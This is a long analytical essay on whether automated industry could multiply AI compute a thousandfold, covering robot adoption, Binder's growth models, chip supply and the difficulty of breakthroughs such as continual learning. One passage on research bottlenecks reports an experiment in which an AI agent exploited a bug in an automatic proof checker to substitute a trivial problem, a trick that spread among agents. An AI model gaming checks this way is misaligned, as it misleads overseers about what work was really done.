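The cost of robots barely affects the estimate, but running equipment day and night shortens it by almost two years. Later doublings are faster because the economy already has the right mix of industries by then. The first doubling corresponds roughly to Nesov's point of parity, because by then industry has added as much generating capacity as people had built before.

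These results assume that a factory or power station starts working as soon as somebody pays for it. If buildings take six months and equipment takes about five weeks, the estimate rises from 2.4 years to roughly four. People might also consume more as the economy grows, leaving less to reinvest. The next table combines both effects, again with equipment running day and night.

| Share of output reinvested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
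|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible without reducing today's consumption | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Reinvesting more than about 70% gains almost nothing, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. Reusing existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, because most of this capital is houses, shops and hospitals, which people still use and which would make poor factories.

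The model makes the optimistic assumptions that every job is automated on the first day and that investors respond immediately, but it also makes the pessimistic assumptions that the economy starts as it was in 2017, with hardly any robots, and keeps that year's production methods. It also groups EUV machines with all other machinery, so it can't show whether chip supply would keep pace with electricity supply.

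Nesov's estimate of three to five years for conversion is therefore close to the middle of the model's results. Seven years would be a safer upper bound, because it covers the slowest case in the table and nearly all of the range from the Epoch AI figures. If robots become useful in 2034, using seven years instead of five moves the late date for parity from 2039 to 2041.

### Building robots before they pay

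As one of Nesov's readers pointed out, governments and investors may pay for robots before they are profitable. China is already doing this. Its companies make about 97% of the world's humanoids, a lead that *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes partly to heavy state support. Enthusiastic private investors could have the same effect. Caballero (2026) argues that over-optimistic share prices can finance a permanent expansion of AI capital, even if the prices later fall.

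An early start could save two and a half to four years, enough to bring the slower estimates back within Nesov's range. If reducer makers carry out their present plans, by 2030 they could supply enough reducers for 1.5–3 million humanoids a year, at least seven times the output at which Denain and Rivière's surge starts. If investors paid for that many robots, the industry would begin the conversion about three doublings ahead, and each doubling takes 10 to 16 months.

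Nesov expects some early production but, by analogy with AI data centres, doubts that it will be large enough to change the dates much. Another reader objected that robots are already profitable. By that reader's figures, the industry grew fivefold in 20 years to $50 billion, and optimists expect it to reach $2.5 trillion by 2035, which would require growth to rise from about 8% a year to 54%. Nesov replied that $2.5 trillion in 2035 would fit the proposed dates, because it is about the size of the car industry.

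Investors who build early also lose money if the robots don't improve. A more sceptical reader compared humanoids with supersonic airliners and fuel-cell cars, which attracted heavy investment and then failed commercially, and with the Segway, which found a small niche. This reader considers humanoids an essentially mature technology with a persistent trade-off between strength and cost. Strain wave gears let a robot lift heavy objects but are expensive, while the cheaper planetary gears are less suitable.

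A shortage of strain wave gears seems unlikely to last through the 2030s, because their production is much easier to expand than that of chips. The doubt about demand is more serious, because most current buyers want humanoids for shows, research or training data. But Nesov's argument doesn't depend on robots having a human shape. The case for humanoids is that most workplaces are designed for human bodies, and that mass production would make a single design for many jobs cheap. Both reasons are weak in a new factory with no human workers. Binder expects most of the work there to be done by robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on wheels, with tools mounted directly on the arms.

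If humanoids failed commercially, the conversion would therefore be delayed mainly in older factories and on building sites, where machines have to work in spaces designed for people. It would matter much more if robots of every shape remained unreliable. Production of robotic arms now doubles only every eight years, and at that rate it would take 80 years to grow a thousandfold.

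## Estimating how fast automated industry doubles

Nesov expects automated industry to double every year once it has caught up with human industry. The economies of rich countries take decades to double, so this looks like the boldest estimate in the argument. Each extra year per doubling would push the final date back by ten years.

### Why an economy that builds its own workers grows faster

A new factory today needs people to work in it, so once everybody has a job, further machines would stand idle. According to Binder, people therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment. If robots and chips can do all the work, factories can make their own workers. The economy can then reinvest far more of its output and keep growing without new inventions.

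The mathematician John von Neumann's growth model, published in English in 1945, describes an economy that puts everything it makes back into production. Such an economy has a maximum self-reproduction rate, which it reaches when all its industries grow at the same rate and in the right proportions.

In 1980 a NASA summer study, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, applied a similar idea to the Moon, sketching a "seed" factory of about 100 tonnes that would build a copy of itself from lunar soil in a year. If every copy did the same, there would be more than a thousand factories after ten years, which is the same arithmetic as Nesov's. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Robin Hanson (2001) added machines that can replace workers to an ordinary growth model and found that growth rates rose at least tenfold. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative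 AI*, concluded that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, and that automating research would speed up the change but might not produce it alone.

### Two rough estimates of a one-year doubling

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human manual workers, for instance by watching through their phones and advising them. This might double each worker's output, triple the output of badly run firms and double the number of manual workers, for a one-off gain of about tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace human hands, and automated factories build more automated factories. In the third, machines become very small, because small things can copy themselves faster, as bacteria do. Nesov's yearly doubling depends only on the second stage.

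Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of that stage in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

About half the cost of making such equipment is human labour, and the robots that replace it would also cost money. Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of the robots. They also think good AI management could get two to four times as much output from the same equipment, which would cut the doubling time to between six months and a year.

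This estimate is limited because it covers only factories, which need electricity and ore. Power stations in particular need much more capital than factories for each dollar of output. The estimate also ignores wear.

The second estimate is the time a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, under expert AI control, might do twice as much per hour. It would then do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months.

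Five months is too short because the price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. Companies usually spread the cost of a factory over about ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, each year's robots have to pay for about ten times as much factory. Suppose factories and equipment make up a share *s* of the robot's price. The doubling time *T*, in years, then satisfies

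240,000 × *T* = 100,000 × [(1 − *s*) + *s* × 10/*T*]

With *s* at 30%, *T* is about 1.3 years, and even with *s* at 100% it is only about two. Forethought also estimates one to two years, then halves this because AI would replace the expensive engineers and managers involved in making robots. That reduction is slightly too large, because halving the robot's cost in the equation only lowers *T* to between 0.9 and 1.4 years. Faster doubling makes the factories more expensive, which offsets part of the saving.

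Davidson and Hadshar call their note rough, and its estimates are not quite consistent. They put the doubling time at about a year in most of the note, but conclude that in the real world the first doublings would probably take "a few years". Production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years when demand was high.

Later doublings should be faster, because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. If robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to take between one and five doublings of output, and the figure for the economy as a whole is about three. Starting from one year per doubling, ten doublings would then take

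3 × 1 + 3 × ½ + 3 × ¼ + ⅛ ≈ 5.4 years

If halving the cost took five doublings of output, the total would be 7.5 years. Nesov's ten years include no such learning.

### Calculating the maximum rate from industry statistics

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026), a series of four posts, includes the whole supply chain. It combines von Neumann's theory with input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. In 1945 Leontief used such tables to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his prediction came within a couple of percentage points.

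An imaginary economy with only two industries, steelworks and machine works, shows how the method works.

1. **List what each industry uses up.** Every new machine contains two tonnes of steel.

2. **List the equipment each industry needs.** A machine in the machine works makes one new machine a year. A machine in the steelworks makes four tonnes of steel a year.

3. **Allow for wear.** A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

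4. **Find the mix that grows fastest.** With 150 machines, the best division is 100 in the machine works and 50 in the steelworks. The steelworks then make 200 tonnes a year, exactly enough for 100 new machines. Fifteen of those replace worn-out machines and 85 are left for growth.

The growth rate *g* is 85/150, or 0.57 a year. New machines immediately help to make others, so growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is

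ln 2 / *g* = 0.69 / 0.57 ≈ 1.2 years

If the economy instead divided its machines equally, it would have more steel than it could use. The machine works would make only 75 machines a year, and growth would fall to 0.40.

Binder does the same calculation for 398 American industries. Each industry's output has to satisfy

output = inputs to all industries + replacement of worn-out equipment + *g* × equipment in use

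A computer finds the largest *g* for which this works everywhere at once. Binder then adds two industries, one making robot bodies and one running data centres, so that every industry's costs include the robots and computing that replace its workers. A robot body costs $30,000 in the central case, and one eight-chip server handles the mental work of about 130 workers.

| How intensively industry uses its equipment | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Doubling time if robots and computing cost ten times as much |
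|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| At full capacity during existing shifts | 0.72 | 0.97 years | 1.7 years |
| Day and night, with stops for maintenance ("emergency" use) | 0.79 | 0.88 years | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the week, without stops | 1.26 | 0.55 years | 1.0 year |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows. Tables for 18 other advanced economies give broadly similar rates.

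In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with 1.1% today. Construction would rise from 4.7% to almost 20%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robots would make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. The growth rates therefore apply only after industry has spent years shifting towards this mix.

### Robot costs, delays, ores and fuel

Binder changes the assumptions one or two at a time. The last column of this table shows how long ten doublings would take at each rate with emergency use of equipment.

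| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 0.79 | 9 |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 15 |
| Buildings delayed by six months, equipment by five weeks | 0.66 | 10½ |
| Buildings delayed by two years, equipment by six months | 0.46 | 15 |
| Worse metal ores | about 0.77 | 9 |
| Oil and gas need five times as much equipment | 0.58 | 12 |
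| All power from nuclear plants | 0.50 | 14 |
| All power from solar panels with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 15½ |
| Short delays, and mining needs twice as much equipment | 0.59 | 12 |
| The same, with people consuming much of the output | 0.32 | 22 |

In a later article, Binder wrote that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. Growth would still be very fast by historical standards, but ten doublings would take six years longer, which matters a great deal for Nesov's bound. A tenfold error in the cost of computing is quite possible, because Binder's central figure comes from an estimate of the human brain's computing power whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

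Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy because resources tied up in an unfinished building could otherwise have produced more. At a continuous growth rate of 0.8 a year, they could have grown almost fivefold in two years. The delays in the table are shorter than construction times because they are averages over everything that goes into a building. If a factory takes six months to build, the first steel sits unused for six months and the last equipment for almost no time, so the average delay is about three months. On that basis, the two-year case describes buildings that take four years to finish.

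Worse ores have little effect on the doubling time, because mining is only a small part of the economy and most of the metal needed is iron, which is plentiful. Copper is the main concern. The average copper content of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. In an economy ten times larger, it might fall to about 0.15%, and each tonne of copper would require 3.3 times as much mining equipment. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals, and separating them could take a hundred times as much energy or more. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

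Oil would run short much sooner. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that an economy five times today's size would need another 2,500–3,500 billion. Coal would last far longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate. The economy would therefore have to electrify, which is slower with present technology because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants all need a lot of equipment for the power they produce. One reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed.

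If the solar economy both had the shorter construction delays and reinvested only half its output, it would grow at about 0.2 a year. Ten doublings would then take 35 years, and Nesov's bound would fail by decades.

This is a general problem with using Binder's results in an upper bound. The maximum rate is how fast an economy could grow if its owners tried as hard as possible, but an upper bound needs a rate that the economy will almost certainly reach. Vasco Grilo makes a similar objection when sharing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. Grilo accepts that the calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible, but thinks they provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

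Binder's main answer is competition. If two countries start with equal industry and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice as much industry as the second after two years. Owners who care about power or market share would find it hard to accept falling that far behind. Binder also leaves out all improvements in technology, and there should be many in ten or twenty years.

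### Faster methods

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how fast the economy could grow with current or past methods. American companies chose their present methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. In an automated economy, labour would be cheap because robots and computing would replace a worker for about 8% of the wage, and borrowing would be expensive because capital tied up in one place could be doubling elsewhere.

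The first saving comes from eliminating everything that exists only for people, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. AI could also manage ordinary plants as well as the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant near the top produces about 50% more than the average from the same inputs, though Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap. Companies could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years makes little sense if the economy doubles every year, because it would be a negligible part of industry by the end of its life. Finally, companies could use more robot workers and less specialised machinery.

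Some old production methods need less equipment than modern ones. A steel mill of 1947, for example, needed less equipment for each tonne of steel, but many more workers. Binder found that the maximum self-reproduction rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, as companies replaced workers with machinery. A computer program therefore chose the best method for each of 97 comparable products from the tables of five different years.

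| Methods, with short construction delays | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Those of 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without anything that exists only for human workers | 0.88 | 9½ months |
| With better management, lighter equipment and more robot labour as well | 1.28–1.41 | about 6 months |
| With the best methods since 1947 | 1.69–1.84 | about 4½ months |

The improvement in the second row is the most reliable, since an automated plant doesn't need offices. The later rows are much more speculative. For example, Binder asked Claude how much lighter each kind of equipment could be, and had no measurements to check the answers against. Still, doubling the growth rate would roughly make up for reinvesting only half of the economy's output.

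### Physical limits

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* turns to future technology and starts from energy. Before a power system can double, it has to generate at least the energy that went into building it. The time this takes is its energy payback time, and the growth rate can't exceed

1 / energy payback time

Today's solar panels take 1.6 years to generate the energy used to make them, so an economy running on them can't grow faster than 0.64 a year, whatever happens in other industries. Machine tools take only about a month to do as much machining as went into making them. If energy were free, the maximum rate in Binder's model of today's economy would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because the industries that make steel and machines would then limit growth.

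Most of the material in a solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder designs a panel to last only one year, a thin plastic film that robots unroll and staple to the ground. With iron-air batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. After including the energy its factories need and the time materials take to process, Binder calculates that the system could double in about 16 days. Even with 12 days of waiting at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time stays within about a month.

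Some parts of the design don't yet exist on a large scale, and the long supply chains for robots and chips could take longer to double than energy production. But biology suggests a similar limit. Davidson and Hadshar note that rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so complex things can copy themselves that fast. These limits are much faster than the yearly doubling Nesov needs, so physics leaves a lot of room for delay and inefficiency.

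Compute could grow a thousandfold with less than a thousandfold growth in the economy, because AI could use a larger share of electricity. If the largest training system used 10 terawatts, a tenth of all AI's power, AI as a whole would use 100 terawatts. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* suggests that AI might eventually take 10–30% of the world's electricity, up from 0.1–0.3%. At 30%, total generation would have to reach about 330 terawatts, or 95 times today's level. That is between six and seven doublings, compared with ten for a thousandfold increase.

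There is enough sunlight for this, since Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold. Binder's minimal panels would cover 5–6% of the world's land and need about 300 million tonnes of copper, less than a third of known reserves. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out earlier, at about 100 terawatts. Industry can also get iodine from seawater, and Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible. Because the panels last only a year, it would also have to recycle them.

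### Whether chips can keep pace

More electricity and robots don't help Nesov's argument without more chips. If advanced chips doubled only every three years, the thousandfold increase in compute would take 30 years, even if everything else doubled every year.

In the comments on Binder's first post, one reader said they had long suspected that advanced chips would be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year with current technology. Binder replied that chipmaking is a small part of the capital an economy needs, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that an economy can compensate for long lead times by building more chip factories in advance. The reader wasn't convinced, because they thought everything depends on whether a huge increase in spending can rapidly expand a very complex industry with long lead times. They added that chips might limit growth at the fourth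 doubling rather than the first, but they still thought a fairly fast industrial explosion was likely.

Binder is right that a long lead time doesn't by itself prevent fast growth. If output doubles every *D* years and a factory takes *L* years to build, the capacity under construction has to be

2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup> − 1

times the capacity already at work.

| Time to build a chip factory | Capacity under construction if output doubles every year | If output doubles every two years |
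|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.4 times existing capacity | 0.2 times |
| One year | 1 times | 0.4 times |
| Two years | 3 times | 1 times |
| Three years | 7 times | 1.8 times |

Chip factories now take two to three years to build, so an industry that doubled every year would need to have three to seven times its existing capacity under construction. No chipmaker would risk building that much today, but an economy that expected the demand to continue could afford to.

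The EUV machines, which limit chip output now, would also be affordable. If AI's chips had doubled to 100 terawatts in the final year, factories would have made 50 terawatts of them that year. At about three and a half machines per gigawatt, that takes some 175,000 machines, roughly 200 times as many as the world might have in 2030. At today's price of about $340 million each, they would cost $60 trillion. That is about half of the world's current annual output, but less than 2% of the annual output of an economy 30 times as large.

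Money may not be enough, however. ASML's most ambitious plans would increase the number of machines by about a quarter each year, doubling it every three years. To double it every year, AI would have to learn the largely unwritten skills of ASML's suppliers, including its mirror makers. It would have several years to learn them before the yearly doublings had to begin. But if some suppliers began to expand only after their customers had, the delays would add up. For example, if it took a year to expand mirror production, another year to build more machines and two years to build a chip factory, the first additional chips would be delayed by four years.

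Binder's reply also addresses a slightly different problem from Nesov's. Because chips are a small part of the economy, they are less likely to stop it from growing. Robots could run on older chips, or on fewer of them, while steel and electricity kept doubling. But Nesov's argument requires the economy to make the chips, and such a small industry could fall far behind without much effect on Binder's growth rate. Another reader suggested that output of less advanced chips might be easy to expand, but this would help robots more than training runs.

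The later posts include some evidence about chips. In the third part, Binder gives chip factories their own startup delay and allows 90 days to process each wafer, then assumes that AI could cut both about threefold. With these and similar delays for other industries, the whole economy still doubles in about a year. But the statistics combine advanced chips with simple ones, and Binder acknowledged in the discussion that data for a larger industry might hide a shortage within it. In the fourth part, Binder considers it plausible that chips, robots and other complex machinery would limit growth more than energy would.

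One doubling a year is therefore a reasonable expectation for industry in general, since better methods should roughly offset the slowdown from consumption and clean energy. That rate is optimistic for advanced chips, so a bound should allow at least 18 months for each doubling of chip output, or 15 years for the ten doublings in the last step. Two years per doubling, or 20 years in total, would be safer if chip factories still take two or three years to build and suppliers still wait for one another.

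## Judging how hard the remaining breakthroughs are

Automated factories could multiply compute on a fairly predictable schedule, but nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come. The last step of Nesov's argument therefore also needs estimates of how much research the missing ideas require and how much faster research goes when compute grows. The arrival date depends far more on the second estimate, although the first may seem less reliable.

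### Which ideas may be missing

Nesov's main candidate for a remaining breakthrough is a strong form of continual learning, in which a model would update all its parameters during use and gain skills as deep as those it now gets from reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues also list continual learning among the missing ingredients, along with a far longer working memory, better decisions in settings that react to the model's actions, and an internal model of the world for simulating the results of actions. They report fairly broad agreement that today's training methods can't reach human-level AGI without some such additions.

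Nesov assumes that AI without continual learning can run its own training, make robots useful and operate factories, so only the last step has to wait for the breakthrough. But if AGI itself needs the missing ingredients, the wait could come before the robots, with no automated industry to shorten it. However, Genewein and colleagues expect many of these ingredients to come from extending current methods, and a very large research community is already working on them.

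One of Nesov's readers thinks the last important problem is learning from few examples, and estimates that models need 1,000 to a million times more data than people do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens takes in roughly 70,000 times as much, which is within the reader's range. The reader expects any method that closes this gap, perhaps one copied from the brain, to bring at least a mild superintelligence.

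Nesov thinks reinforcement learning is limited because developers can't apply many lessons to a model in use without gradually damaging it, not because examples are scarce. Developers can automatically generate many related training tasks from a single failure in real use, so the model needs little data about the original situation. This argument is convincing for skills that a model can practise on a computer, but less so for running a chip plant, where realistic practice may use up weeks of production.

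Other sceptics doubt that models can cope with anything really new. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes how models of early 2025 handled a sliding puzzle. Several moved pieces diagonally, which the rules forbade, and GPT-4.5 said a 30-move solution was the shortest when 15 moves were enough. Claude found the 15-move solution only when the user first asked how to solve such puzzles in general. The post predicted that developers could easily fix every example by training on it, but that such fixes would prove nothing. But the model-building cycle works by finding gaps and training on them, so the criticism weakens Nesov's bound only if new gaps appear faster than AI can close them.

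Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suspects a deeper limit, the "abstraction barrier". Current models recombine concepts that people have already formed, and may be unable to form basic new ones from raw experience. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only what people knew before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. But no single person could have done so either. People needed more than two centuries of intermediate steps, and Nesov already assumes that AI would need a long chain of them too. The example therefore doesn't show that a machine couldn't take the first step.

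### What continual-learning research has achieved

A neural network that learns a new task tends to lose its old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *CLaaS* (2026) traces the problem back to work from 1989 and cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models grow. Researchers have several ways to reduce it.

| Approach | How it protects old skills | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
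| Replay | Mixes examples of old tasks into the new training | The developer has to keep old data and spend compute on it again |
| Restricted updates | Changes the network only in ways that hardly affect old tasks | Each new skill leaves less room for the next |
| Added modules | Leaves the original network alone and stores new skills in small add-ons | The system has to pick the right add-on for each request |
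| Memory that learns during use | Lets a small part of the network keep changing as it reads | Most of the network learns nothing |

*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites work from 2025 or 2026 on all four. *Replay on Demand* (2026) applies replay to continued pretraining, in which a developer trains a finished model on new material. *CLaaS* is closer to what Nesov has in mind, because its model learns by reinforcement from the results of its own actions in real use while rehearsing earlier experiences.

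Some training methods also cause less forgetting than others. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) cites *RL's Razor*, which found that models forget less when they learn by reinforcement from their own attempts than when they imitate examples. It also cites *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), in which a model that has seen a demonstration teaches a copy of itself that hasn't.

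These results make it more plausible that continual learning will come from improving known methods. But reducing forgetting over a few tasks is much easier than keeping a model working well through thousands of deep updates. Forgetting can also be hard to notice. *Hidden forgetting in continual multimodal learning*, another 2026 paper, describes models that keep answering correctly while their answers lose their connection to the images they are supposed to describe.

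Nesov doesn't think it very unlikely that people will need another 15 years to solve strong continual learning, because the problem is already very old. A crude rule of thumb supports this. If all we know about a problem is that it has been open for 37 years, the chance that it stays open for another 15 is 37/(37 + 15), or 71%. But researchers now work on continual learning much harder than they did in 1989. If the next 15 years bring ten times as much work as the field has done so far, applying the rule to effort instead of time lowers the chance that it stays open to 1/11, or 9%. A solution within 15 years is therefore likely, but not certain enough for a forecaster to rely on when setting an upper bound.

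### Routes that need fewer new ideas

Of the four routes to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe, only one depends by definition on a radically new algorithm.

| Route | What it needs | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| More compute, data and larger models | Growth through several more orders of magnitude | Whether scale alone brings new kinds of ability |
| New kinds of algorithm | A network design or training method unlike today's | Nobody can predict when one will appear |
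| Large groups of AGIs | Ways to specialise and divide the work | Whether near-identical copies gain much by cooperating |
| AI that improves AI | Reliable tests of abilities beyond the human level | Whether the improvement continues or soon fades |

Genewein and colleagues imagine running millions or billions of human-level AGIs, each orders of magnitude faster than today's systems. They find it hard to deny that this would be a step to superintelligence, even if no single system were smarter than a person. Nesov's slow learners might fall short of this, because every copy of a model has the same gaps until its developer trains the next model. But the copies could build on each other's work through software, papers and simulators, much as people build a culture without changing their brains.

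These alternatives could make the upper bound earlier but not later. Nesov's argument is cautious in assuming that AI must find a breakthrough.

### How the difficulty affects the wait

A simple formula can only illustrate how long that breakthrough would take, because nobody knows the right values to put into it.

Suppose the missing ideas need *N* years of work at the pace research has reached when automated industry matches human industry. If compute then doubles every year, it has grown by a factor of 2<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. Suppose also that research speed grows as compute to the power *k*, so that research is then 2<sup>*kt*</sup> times as fast as at the start. Adding up all the work done during a wait of *W* years gives

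(2<sup>*kW*</sup> − 1) / (*k* × ln 2) = *N*

and solving for the wait gives

*W* = (1/*k*) × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *N* × *k* × ln 2)

A thousandfold increase in compute makes research a thousand times faster if *k* is 1, about 32 times faster if *k* is 0.5, and less than six times faster if *k* is 0.25.

| Work needed at the starting pace | Wait if *k* = 1 | Wait if *k* = 0.5 | Wait if *k* = 0.25 |
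|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 6 years | 10 years | 17 years |
| 300 years | 8 years | 13 years | 23 years |
| 1,000 years | 9 years | 17 years | 30 years |
| 10,000 years | 13 years | 24 years | 43 years |

When *k* is 1, a problem a hundred times harder takes less than seven years longer, because most of the work happens in the last few doublings. Reducing *k* from 1 to 0.25 adds about 20 years to a 1,000-year problem. We can therefore calculate a useful bound without knowing whether the missing breakthrough needs one century of work or ten, as long as we have some idea of what *k* is.

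Nesov in effect assumes that *k* is 1, expecting the industrial explosion to speed up the model-building cycle about as fast as compute grows, making it ten times faster by 2038–2043 and a hundred times faster by 2042–2047. If compute doubled every year for ten years, a *k* of 1 would yield almost 1,500 years of work, a *k* of 0.5 about 90 years, and a *k* of 0.25 only 27. Solving a 300-year problem in those ten years would require a *k* of at least about 0.72.

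Slower growth in compute has the same effect as a lower *k*. If compute doubles every two years and *k* is 1, the wait is the same as if compute doubles every year and *k* is 0.5. A shortage of EUV machines and a poor return on extra compute would compound each other. If compute doubled every two years and *k* were 0.5, a 1,000-year problem would take 30 years.

### Experiments that have to wait for each other

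A laboratory with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments at once, but it may not learn twice as much. Some experiments are redundant, and others only make sense after earlier results are in. If doubling the number of experiments raises the pace of progress by only 40%, *k* is about 0.5. *k* differs from Eth and Davidson's *r*, which measures how much software improves with the total research effort.

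Some of the waiting in research may not get any shorter. Genewein and colleagues point out that even researchers that think at superhuman speed have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. Physical experiments are even harder to speed up, because more compute doesn't make a chemical reaction go faster.

Suppose a fixed share of research time can't be shortened, while the rest shrinks in proportion to compute. If the share is 1%, research can never go more than 100 times as fast. A 300-year problem would then take nine and a half years, instead of just under eight if all of the research could be sped up. If the share is 10%, the limit is ten times as fast, and the same problem would take 33 years. A 1,000-year problem would take 103 years. Once research reaches such a limit, more compute no longer helps, and the time a problem takes is again proportional to its difficulty.

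AI research should have a small fixed share, because most of its experiments run on computers, but the need for reliable tests could make it larger. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick quickly spread through the group, although other agents tried to warn the organisers. Extra compute makes agents better at finding such bugs. If people have to examine every surprising result, research can go no faster than they can check, however many chips there are.

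### Ideas that get harder to find

In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity falls as fields mature. They estimated that it halves every 13 years across the American economy, so people have to double their research effort in that time to keep up the same rate of progress. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) describes this result and the controversy over it. One proposed cause of the decline is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute. That cause should matter less for AI, because one training run gives the same knowledge to every copy of a model.

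Genewein and colleagues consider the problem manageable. They cite Bloom's estimate that maintaining the historical pace of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. A company with artificial researchers could run 18 times as many within hours by moving chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new chips.

This reply works well for a moderate number of doublings, but faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose every 13 years' worth of ordinary progress doubles the effort that further progress needs, however quickly AI makes that progress. The next table converts years of progress at the old rate into the work they would require, then applies the formula.

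| Progress needed, at the old rate | Work needed at the starting pace | Wait if *k* = 1 | Wait if *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 250 years | 7 years | 13 years |
| 100 years | 3,900 years | 11 years | 21 years |
| 300 years | 170 million years | 27 years | 52 years |

So it matters what a forecaster means by a breakthrough that would take centuries. When *k* is 1, ten years of doubling are enough for a breakthrough that would take 300 years with a constant number of researchers, but they are nowhere near enough for one that would take 300 years with a research community that doubled every 13 years. Nesov doesn't distinguish the two. The second meaning is probably too pessimistic for continual learning, which people might well solve within a few decades. An average for the whole economy also may not apply to AI research.

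### Discoveries that depend on scale

Some algorithms are worth using only on a large enough computer. For example, the transformer's advantage over older recurrent networks is small in small models and grows with model size. A laboratory that could run only small experiments might have tried the transformer and seen little reason to keep it.

Nesov wrote that transformers in some sense took more than 60 years to invent, so a long wait for the next such idea would not be strange. A reader replied in the discussion under *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* that transformers were useless until computers were fast enough, because even a minimal one needs tens of millions of parameters. Early computers could not have run the video game Minecraft either, the reader argued, so nobody would say that it took decades to invent.

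A calculation suggests that ordinary researchers became able to test the transformer only about five years before it appeared in 2017. Training a transformer with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens takes about 10<sup>17</sup> operations. The fastest computer of 1964, at about 3 million operations a second, would have needed more than a thousand years. A leading supercomputer of 1993 would have needed about three weeks, but hardly anyone had access to one or to that much digital text. By 2012 a single graphics card could do the job in two or three days.

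If that is typical, progress in AI depends heavily on compute. The reader who attributed more than 90% of algorithmic progress to compute growth concluded that a slowdown in compute would slow everything else. If so, slow compute growth in the 2030s would make a breakthrough in that decade less likely, but progress should speed up again once automated industry multiplies compute. This supports a high *k* in the years that matter for the bound. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the roughly threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Researchers can test small changes side by side, which also favours a high *k*.

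Continual learning fits this pattern less well. Forgetting occurs even in tiny networks, so researchers have had enough compute to study it since the 1980s, and they still haven't solved it. The solution may, like the transformer, show its value only in large models, but a cautious forecaster should not assume so. For an upper bound, setting *k* at 0.5 seems reasonable, with 1 as an optimistic case. *k* could also be 0.25, in which case the bound would be too late to be very useful.

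### Mathematical proofs as evidence of invention

Mathematics offers the best evidence so far on whether AI can make conceptual breakthroughs. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) explains that a proof can succeed through a new concept, a powerful extension of existing methods, or a calculation that was previously infeasible. Abel and Galois both showed that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Galois did so with concepts that transformed algebra, while mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof.

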